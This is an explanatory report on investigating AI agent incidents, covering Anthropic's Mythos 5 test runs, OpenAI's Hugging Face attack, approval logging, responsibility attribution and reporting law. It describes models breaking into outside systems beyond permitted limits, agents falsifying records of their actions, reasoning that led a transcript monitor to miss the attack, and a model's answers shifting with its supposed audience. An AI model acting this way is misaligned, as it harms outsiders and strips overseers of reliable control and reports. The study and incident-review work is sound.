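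Each replay begins with the model's earlier actions in place. If the model has spent 60 steps working towards an attack, it may continue partly because it has started, and the experiment can't show why it started. Anthropic also used other models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand.

### What the recreated test shows

To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

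These differences are strong evidence that the choice of model matters, because the models faced the same kind of situation. AISI's tests support this, since Mythos 5 also overstepped in them, although AISI had deliberately provided internet access. But the results don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next, and Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models.

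The percentages are not estimates of how often these models would attack real systems. Another AI system ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent at work meets an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model also treated the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake in its reasoning, which was correct in this exercise but wrong in the real incidents.

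A model that suspects it is being tested might act harmfully more often because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or less often because it concludes that someone is checking. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a training decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included some impossible tasks, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy. It left them out of the other version's training, and that version also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs.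 Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained copy of the model more of this kind of practice. It averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The decision to skip the practice therefore probably contributed to the model's fault, even if, like the decisions behind the other faults, it looked acceptable on the evidence available at the time.

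### Why both explanations can be true

If Anthropic had stopped at its July explanation, it might have sealed the environments and done little about the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 could then have caused similar trouble wherever someone gave it internet access on purpose. If everyone had blamed the models instead, Irregular's next customer might have run a different model in an environment that still had internet access.

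The companies also had reasons to prefer particular explanations. For a company that sells the model, an operational failure is less embarrassing than a flaw in the model, so Anthropic's later criticism of Mythos 5 is more credible because it goes against the company's interests. Irregular, which sells tests to the developers, argues that the name mix-up reveals nothing notable about any specific model, because the real website was easy to break into. That is a reasonable point about the models' hacking ability, but it doesn't explain why some of them attacked a company they recognised as real, or why Mythos 5 went to such lengths on PyPI.

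The two causes multiply. Suppose 1% of test environments are open by accident, and a model attacks outsiders in 80% of the tests where it can. It then attacks outsiders in 0.8% of all tests. With a model that attacks in 30% of those tests, the figure falls to 0.3%. If better checks leave only 0.1% of environments open, the figure is 0.08% with the first model and 0.03% with the second. It makes little sense to ask what share of the original 0.8% was the model's fault, because eliminating either cause would bring the figure to zero.

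The two causes can also undermine the same safeguard. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The false claim in the prompt may have encouraged the model's mistaken conclusion, which contributed to the monitor's failure. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably in its tests.

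### Later findings from METR and Irregular

METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently, but its findings do not appear to be public yet. It has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a company report from August, and METR (2026) evaluates how well Claude Mythos 5.2 can do AI research. Neither investigates the incidents, so most of what is known about the models' behaviour still comes from Anthropic.

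Irregular's technical chief, Omer Nevo, said that the company had finished analysing what happened and that its relationships with customers had grown stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Lahav's statement in November about the isolation controls is the most specific explanation the company has given, but it leaves open which company was supposed to confirm that the environments were sealed and whether the two had ever agreed on this in writing.

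## What logs must record to show how approvals combined

Agents produce detailed logs, so investigators can usually learn what an agent did. They have much more difficulty learning why people allowed it, or which company was supposed to check what, because that information is scattered across old e-mails, settings pages and the memories of people who now know the outcome.

### Why "approved" explains so little

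In the invoice case, the manufacturer's payments log would contain twelve lines, each with a new invoice number, the amount £4,900 and the word "approved". Every line would be correct, but none would mention finance, procurement or treasury, because the software was applying rules that those departments had changed earlier. An investigator could read the whole log without learning that the rules had changed.

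Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that a company followed its process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. A log that lets someone replay a decision may still not let them judge it. Replaying the manufacturer's agent would reproduce the twelve payments without explaining why three sensible departments had allowed them.

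Solozobov also proposes a six-part record for each automated decision. He concludes that systems that follow fixed rules fill in five of the six parts by design, while AI agents fill in none because they split decisions among sub-agents and outside services. He hasn't tested this. "None" seems too pessimistic for a single agent that logs every step, but it is more plausible when several companies each hold part of the log.

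### What an approval record should contain

An approval record is a note that a person or the software makes when someone grants a permission, changes a rule or lets an action go ahead. It needs six kinds of information, and each could have settled a question that earlier incidents left open:

| What to record | A question it could have settled |
|---|---|
| Who approved, and with what authority | Could OpenAI's on-call staff have stopped the test on June 27? |
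| What the approver saw | Did those staff know that agents had reached the internet in May? |
| Scope and expiry | Did anyone intend Crane's token for web addresses to delete data? |
| Safeguards removed, and safeguards relied on | Did Anthropic expect Irregular to check that the tests were offline? |
| System version | Which models did AISI have in mind when it accepted the risk of internet access? |
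| Refusals and overrides | Did the AWS engineer bypass a second approval, or never see a request for one? |

The approver has to write the record when giving the approval. The hindsight experiments suggest that someone who writes it after an accident will struggle to leave out what they have learned since. The record should also include a copy of the screen or document that the approver saw, because a later description may add context that the screen lacked. The log should include refusals too, because an agent or an impatient colleague can take a rejected request to someone else. If the log contains only the second person's approval, the permission looks uncontroversial.

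Approvers won't fill in six fields for every approval prompt from a coding agent. Software can fill in most of them, but only the approver knows which other safeguards they are counting on. A company could ask about those safeguards only for lasting permissions, rule changes and irreversible actions.

Companies often have less than this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead documenting a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, what triggers an intervention, and where problems are escalated.

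### Linking approvals to actions

A trace is a linked record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and approvals in one run. To build one, the company gives each run and each approval its own identifier, then tags every action with the identifiers of its run and of the approvals that permitted it. The agent also sends the run's identifier with each request to an outside service, which stores the identifier in its own log.

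The records and the links between them form a graph. An investigator can start from a payment or a deletion and follow the links back to every approval it depended on, including approvals from people who had never heard of one another.

At PocketOS, these links were missing. Railway received a command with a valid token, but the customer held the agent's session log, and the reason for creating the token was in Crane's memory. If the token had carried the ID of an approval record marked "web addresses only", Railway's software could have compared the command with the token's purpose before deleting anything.

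The links are harder to maintain when agents delegate work. Reid and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind a joint decision is spread across several agents, so no single log contains all of it. They suggest a standard form for each handover, listing the sender, the receiver, the task, its objective and the relevant context. They also suggest testing the records by measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers can reconstruct finished jobs from them. This is a good test because a company can run it before an incident occurs.

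### The record for the invoice case

Suppose the manufacturer had kept approval records, and that finance made its change first, then procurement, then treasury:

| | Finance | Procurement | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Head of accounts | Supplier manager | Cash manager |
| What the approver saw | Cost of reviewing small invoices | Complaints from unpaid suppliers | The bank's charges |
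| Scope and expiry | Invoices below £5,000, one year | All approved suppliers, one year | All payments, one year |
| Safeguard removed | Human review | Rejection of re-issued invoices | Hourly settlement |
| Safeguard relied on | Rejection of re-issued invoices | Hourly settlement | Rejection of re-issued invoices |
| System version | Rule set 7 | Rule set 8 | Rule set 9 |
| Refusals or overrides | None | None | None |

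The conflict is now visible in the middle of the table. A database holding one list of removed safeguards and another of safeguards relied on, for all approvals in force, could find it with a short query:

```sql
SELECT relied_on.department, relied_on.safeguard, removed.department
FROM relied_on
JOIN removed ON removed.safeguard = relied_on.safeguard;
```

The query lists every safeguard that one department has removed while another still relies on it. It returns three results. Finance and treasury both rely on the rejection of re-issued invoices, which procurement has removed, and procurement relies on hourly settlement, which treasury has removed. Finance's conflict would have appeared when procurement saved its change, and the other two when treasury saved its own, all before the supplier sent any bills.

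The query gives a warning before all three approvals are in force because it compares assumptions instead of checking for losses. This also causes some false alarms. With only finance's and procurement's changes in force, the query would report a conflict that could not yet cause a loss.

The query also depends on people using the same names. If finance calls the safeguard "the duplicate check" and procurement calls it "the re-issue filter", the query finds no match, so the company needs a shared list of safeguards to choose from. People also rely on things without noticing, so they may leave that field blank. The query would still have found two of the three conflicts if only treasury had left it blank, but none if all three departments had.

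Linked payment records provide a second chance to catch the overpayment. If each re-issued bill included the original maintenance job's number, the queue would show £9,800 against a debt of £4,900 at hour 4, 44 hours before settlement.

### What else investigators need

Ezell and colleagues set out what developers and deployers should put in an incident report, and what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

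| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or harmless parts of the logs | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings, links to public documents | Training and testing documents, and a list of changes for each new version |
| Tools | Each tool's identity, version, possible actions and access requirements | How the agent gained access, what it tried to do, and the tool's state before, during and after |

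The list of changes is especially useful for finding drift. The tool's state matters because it can determine whether an action is harmless or disastrous. For example, it is hard to judge "delete volume" without knowing whether the volume held test data.

An approval record shows who granted a permission, what that person saw and which safeguards they relied on. The proposal has no separate entry for these details. Its closest entry, how the agent gained access, would show that an agent used a stored password but not why anyone thought that was safe.

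### Why an agent's reasoning is evidence and not a full account

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can help to show why a model failed when its behaviour fits more than one explanation. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in an e-mail. From public information, they could not tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden instructions as a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures need different repairs, and the model's reasoning might show which one happened.

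But the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the malicious package, the model's answers were more likely to acknowledge possible harm after it was told that no outside observer would see them. Because the model's account changed with its supposed audience, it can't be taken at face value.

Reid and colleagues still rate these written records of reasoning among the best tools available, partly because models cannot solve some tasks without writing certain steps down. Investigators can use the reasoning to form a hypothesis, then test it by checking the agent's actions or by editing the transcript and running it again. Developers can spoil this evidence through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating, and Reid and colleagues advise against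 using safety monitors' scores in training.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Everyone involved in an incident may have a reason to alter or dispute the log. An agent may also be able to access it, as OpenAI's agents presumably could with logs on the package store they controlled. The simplest protection is to store logs where the agent has no permission to write.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a stronger log for groups of agents and robots. Each message carries its author's digital signature, lists the earlier messages it acts on, and states the effect its author intended. At regular intervals, the system computes a short code from all the messages so far and gives it to every party. Changing an old message would change the code, so the other parties could detect the edit.

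Audita then calculates each party's degree of responsibility. It discards any command whose effect never reached the harm, then finds the smallest set of decisions, X, whose reversal would have prevented the harm while certain other facts, W, stayed as they were. Each party with a decision in X receives a degree of 1 ÷ (number of decisions in X + number of facts in W). If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, both must be reversed to prevent it, so each gets ½.

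In the invoice case, reversing any one of the three approvals would have prevented the loss, so each department's degree of involvement is 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, as is the supplier's for its re-issuing rule. These figures don't have to add up to 1. Under Audita, a party is at fault only if it also breached a duty registered beforehand. Without such a duty, all four parties would be fully involved and none at fault. If the manufacturer had required anyone changing the agent's rules to check the other approvals, all three departments would have been at fault on the same facts. In Du and Chen's tests, changing only the registered duties altered the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases.

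Audita was tested on teams of language models solving school-level maths problems, with faults deliberately added. Each method's error was the total gap between the responsibility it reported and the correct figures. Asking a language model to read the log and name a culprit gave an average error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for the version of Audita meant for everyday use. In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the one that should have caught it, so naming one culprit was bound to be wrong.

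Du and Chen also built simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. In 300 of the simulated accidents, nobody was responsible. Audita blamed nobody in these cases, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A chatbot that a company uses to read its logs and explain what went wrong could make the same mistake. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the records, an innocent party took the blame in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed version.

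All of this evidence comes from simulations. The correct answers also use the same definition of responsibility as Audita, so its perfect scores on the robot accidents show that it calculates properly, not that the definition is right. Exact results require rerunning the incident, which is possible only when a company controls the models itself. On ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, Audita did no better than a language model. It would also miss anything said outside the record, such as a promise made over the telephone. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination out of the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't blame any innocent party for it.

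### Stored logs and undetected incidents

Anthropic had transcripts of all four of its incidents but did not know about them for months. It began searching after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company relied on an AI agent to search, and the agent missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

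Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Reviewing all 481 million at one minute each would take a person about 4,000 working years, so software has to do most of the reviewing.

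The search found all four known incidents, which is modest evidence that it works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four 6% of the time. But with only four incidents, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 47% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and a different kind of incident might not leave the same signs.

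If each machine had logged the result of a connection test at the start, one query could have found most of the exposed runs. The settings alone would presumably have shown these tests as offline, so logs should include what the software measured as well as what people intended.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to October reports by Fortune and The Business Times. The tip was treated as spam. Anthropic presumably had a record of the run, and the police had the tip, but neither could easily connect the two. If the agent had labelled its message as coming from an AI system and included a run number, the police could have reported it to Anthropic the same day.

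### Reasons to record less

Complete logs contain customers' messages, passwords and business secrets, so they are worth stealing. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted versions in incident reports, keeping the full logs for investigators, and storing logs longer when an agent handles money or other sensitive tasks. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some customers have agreements that prevent developers from storing anything, which may leave investigators with very little to examine.

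Companies can keep approval records much longer than other logs, because these records are small and contain little about customers. They also need to, because if a company deletes everything after six months, a permission granted in January may still be in force in September, when the record explaining it is gone.

**Approvers have an incentive to leave out their doubts**, which is harder to deal with. Suppose finance's manager writes, "I assume someone else is checking for repeats." After a loss, that sentence shows the manager had seen the gap, while a colleague who wrote nothing just looks unlucky. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about legal liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents. If companies use a form to ask every approver which safeguards they rely on, answering becomes routine and a blank stands out. But people will still choose the safest-looking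 answer if they expect their words to be used against them.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists what to record only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance, which must log who verified the results. It doesn't require any system to record what an approver saw or which other safeguards they relied on.

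Companies that provide or deploy high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* and the European Commission's *Article 26* set out. Six months would not have been long enough for Anthropic's January incident, which staff found in August.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to two dates:

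- **December 2, 2027**, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls into neither high-risk group, so these articles would not require its manufacturer to log anything.

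## How to review an incident that has no single cause

A reviewer who looks for one cause can explain an incident poorly, even with complete logs. Accident researchers have developed several methods that also examine the wider organisation, but these depend on people being willing to talk and investigators being free to ask questions.

### Where repeated "why" questions stop

Many companies use root-cause analysis, which traces a failure back to the condition that started it. A popular version, the "five whys", comes from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing lacked oil. The pump supplying the oil was working badly because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because no filter kept out metal scrap. Fitting a filter solves the problem, whereas a new fuse would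 soon blow too.

Each question about an incident has one main answer. In the invoice case, asking why the agent accepted repeated bills leads to procurement, asking why nobody noticed leads to finance, and asking why so many bills built up leads to treasury. All three answers are true, so the reviewer's choice of question determines which department gets the blame.

Rasmussen argued in 1990 that a chain of causes has no natural end. Investigators stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix, which is often a person to retrain or a component to replace. Amazon stopped at a person when it blamed "user error", and Crane came close to stopping at a component when he used his agent's confession.

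Reviewers could follow every branch instead, but if each answer had two causes, five rounds of questions would produce 62 causes. They need some way to organise what they find.

### Four ways to organise the causes

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people close to the accident, and others from earlier decisions by managers, which Reason called latent conditions. To use the model, reviewers have to know what the defences were. In the invoice case they would list human review and the rejection of re-issued bills. They could easily miss hourly settlement, which procurement was relying on, because treasury thought of it as a banking arrangement.

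Kroll and colleagues object that Reason's Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. That is a fair criticism of the picture of slices with holes, but less fair to Reason, who traced many of the holes to management.

Rasmussen's AcciMap arranges events and decisions by level, from government and regulators through company management down to the equipment, and links them with arrows. For the manufacturer, it would show that two of the three changes had the same origin, because finance and treasury were both trying to save money.

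Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts with how work normally goes. Reviewers describe each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then look for ordinary variations that reinforce one another. The method would quickly expose the mismatch between a supplier that checks for payment every four hours and a customer that pays every 48 hours.

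Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), people and software at every level are controllers. Each gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model is out of date. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the review method built on STAMP.

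| Method | What reviewers put in | What they get out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese | Defences and the gaps in them | A list of failed defences and the conditions behind them | Misses safeguards that nobody recognised as safeguards |
| AcciMap | Events and decisions at each level | One diagram of causes, from regulators to equipment | Has no standard categories, so accidents are hard to compare |
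| FRAM | Everyday activities and how they vary | A map of variations that can combine | Becomes hard to read as activities multiply |
| CAST | Controllers, instructions, feedback and beliefs | Flaws in control and changes to correct them | Takes time and training |

The choice of review method may matter less than the methods' inventors suggest. In 2014, Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson applied a Swiss-cheese method, AcciMap and STAMP to the same British train derailment. They found that all three could be used to analyse the wider system. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, while the other two allowed findings to be presented more concisely. The researchers studied only one accident and did all three analyses themselves, so what they learned from one may have helped with the others.

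### CAST applied to the invoice case

The loss is the £53,900 overpayment. A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a system state that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, it is a payment queue containing more than the manufacturer owes for a job. The hazard appeared 44 hours before the loss. The reviewers turn it into a rule the system should have enforced: total payments for a job must never exceed its price.

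**The control structure.** Suppose finance and treasury report to a finance director, and procurement to an operations director. All three departments set rules for the payments agent, but only the chief executive has authority over all of them. Each department mainly sees the benefit of its own change. Finance spends fewer hours on reviews, procurement gets fewer complaints from suppliers, and treasury pays lower bank charges. By those measures, all three changes were successful until the money left the company's account.

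**What each controller assumed.** The reviewers ask why each decision made sense and what information would have changed it.

| Controller | Assumption | Information that would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments agent | A new invoice number means a new debt | The job number on every bill |
| Finance | An unreviewed mistake costs at most £5,000 | The total queued for each job |
| Procurement | A re-issued bill means the original was lost | Notice of the longer settlement cycle |
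| Treasury | Paying later does not change the amount | Notice that the agent now accepted re-issued bills |
| Supplier's agent | No payment after four hours means a lost invoice | A message saying "received, awaiting payment" |
| The two directors | Small rule changes need no joint review | One list of all changes to the agent's rules |

The structure as a whole had flaws. Nobody was responsible for the rule about total payments. Each department judged its change against the previous rules and had no routine way to tell the others about it.

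**Recommendations.** The reviewers might propose four changes:

- The payments agent should block any payment that takes a job's total above its price.
- One named person should approve every change to the agent's rules after seeing the others in force.
- Accounts staff should receive a daily list of jobs with more than one bill in the queue.
- The manufacturer should ask the supplier to accept an automatic receipt as proof that an invoice has arrived.

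The block alone would have prevented this loss, provided every bill had a job number. The daily list would have been a good backup, since the last one before settlement would have shown at least seven bills for the same job. The named approver matters more for other losses, because the next harmful combination may not involve duplicate bills.

The list leaves out retraining the three managers because well-trained replacements with the same information would probably have made the same decisions. CAST doesn't eliminate hindsight bias. After any loss, reviewers can think of feedback that would have helped, so they still have to ask whether anyone had reason to collect it beforehand.

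### Three kinds of cause, and the level they leave out

These methods predate AI agents and do little to explain why a model behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues propose three groups of causes that are more useful here, especially their division of cognitive errors into four types. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (an error of observation), fail to realise that a subscription needs repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out the handling of failed payments (execution). These categories describe behaviour, and using them doesn't require assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

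The scheme draws partly on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use. That system has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influences. Ezell and colleagues adapt the lower two levels well but provide no category for the upper two, although they describe incidents as chains that begin with organisational practices. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows what this omits:

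| Kind of cause | Example from the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|
| System | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into their environment |
| Contextual | Agents received impossible tasks and shared a package store |
| Cognitive | An agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission |
| Organisational (not in the scheme) | Leaders approved a restart without knowing about the message board |

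A reviewer who used only the first three rows might recommend better training and a better sandbox, and leave the approval process unchanged. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, so a company could add the missing level.

### What earlier disasters add

Kroll and colleagues concentrate on that missing level and identify six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn. Organisations perceive risk poorly, reward the wrong things, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

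Silicon Valley Bank is one example. Its risk staff ran a test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed it. Reviewers of an agent incident could similarly ask whether the company responded to the last unwelcome test result by changing the agent or the test.

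Some of the examples are weaker than others. The cause of the USS Scorpion's sinking is still disputed, though Kroll and colleagues connect the submarine's loss with a shortened overhaul. They also write that investigators at Chernobyl found no departure from procedure by the operators. In 1992, international advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, but still found that the operators had broken some rules.

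The advice on dissent is more persuasive. Experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the person is only playing a part, yet companies often respond to an incident by appointing one. Critics need information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. It also helps to agree in advance which concerns will stop the work, so that nobody has to win the argument under pressure.

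Google and other technology companies do this with "error budgets". A service that is supposed to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up that time, the team delays new features, and a manager who wants to launch anyway has to justify the exception. A company could set a similar limit on an agent's unauthorised actions, and allow none that the company can't reverse.

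Kroll and colleagues accept that better models help, but they think AI developers rely too much on improving components. Tests of Anthropic's models suggest that the model itself still matters, because Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the others in the same simulated exercise. A review that considered only the organisation would have missed that difference.

### Blameless review and just culture

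All of these methods depend on people admitting what they did and knew. In a blameless review, the organization encourages this by promising not to look for someone to punish. Just culture, which Reason and others developed in the 1990s, offers narrower protection. In the version that many hospitals use, managers support someone who made an honest mistake, coach someone who slipped into a risky habit and discipline someone who was reckless. Somebody still has to decide which category applies, and Dekker has argued that who decides matters more than exactly where the line between categories falls.

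Protection from punishment can greatly increase reporting. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave aviation staff confidentiality and immunity when they reported their own mistakes. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

Evidence from hospitals is mixed. In 1996, Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with better leadership recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses felt safer reporting them. So a company shouldn't treat a rise in reports after it introduces blameless review as a sign that its agents have become more dangerous. But a 2018 study by Marc Edwards concluded that the wide adoption of just culture in American hospitals had not made staff less reluctant to report or ended the culture of blame,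 so announcing a policy may do little if staff don't believe it.

Critics also object that concluding "the system failed" can be convenient for the people who run the system. Perrow made a similar complaint about Vaughan's account of Challenger, arguing that it attributed to culture what was really managers exercising power over engineers. A blameless review of the AWS interruption could recommend clearer permissions without asking who set the target of 80% weekly use for Kiro.

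The objection is fair for reviews that stop at the operators and their tools. It is weaker against CAST, in which reviewers list directors in the same table as everyone else and ask what they assumed. Reviewers can promise not to punish people and still state who made each decision. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with strong safety records tend to investigate failures without making blame the main remedy, while keeping it clear who is accountable for decisions. But a company's own staff may find it hard to list their chief executive in the table, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

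### Who investigates, and on whose terms

OpenAI investigated its own incident and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved.

OpenAI set the period for that study as June 26 to July 13, but almost every transcript the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, gives only July 7 to 13 as the period in scope in his summary for Redwood. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had proposed before the agreement that investigators study both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges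 independent root cause investigations* describes experiments METR suggested, such as removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Within those limits, OpenAI cooperated. It first planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. In roughly 7% of these, agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions, though only in small tests. However, Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could say if it removed anything important.

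*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also acknowledges a less visible pressure on its investigators, who knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the copy posted to the LessWrong forum blamed OpenAI's terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

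The NTSB investigates transport accidents under federal law. It chooses what to examine, can subpoena evidence and publishes its own conclusions. It doesn't regulate the industry or decide who is liable, and courts can't use its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers can contribute expertise, but the board alone determines the cause.

METR's agreement with Anthropic on the four cybersecurity incidents falls between these arrangements:

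| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Invitation | Agreement with the company | Federal law |
| Subject | Agents' behaviour in a set period | All four incidents | Whatever the board thinks relevant |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with nine researchers | Transcripts from beyond the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information | Wreckage, records and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary |
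| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Usually one to two years |

The wider access matters because a review limited to the days of an attack can't find a decision that someone made months earlier. Anthropic still had to agree to that access. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended on November 4. In late November, a list of updates from METR included no report on the incidents. The list also omitted the August report on OpenAI, so METR may have published a report on the incidents without listing it.

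In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. This work covered some of what the August study had to leave out.

METR's terms with Anthropic also changed. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days later, but they had taken on the work under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check that evidence.

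An AI equivalent of the NTSB could investigate without an invitation, but it would still need staff who understand the models. It would probably depend on developers for some of that knowledge, as the NTSB does on manufacturers. The NTSB also issues a finding of "probable cause" for each accident, so even an independent investigator can encourage people to look for one culprit.

### What companies have to report

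Outside investigators can study an incident only if they know about it. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This requirement will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

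Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also calls for a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and what contributed to them. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use. A company could complete an analysis that covered the model thoroughly but left out the company's own approvals.

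California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
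- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The report has to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to explain the causes.

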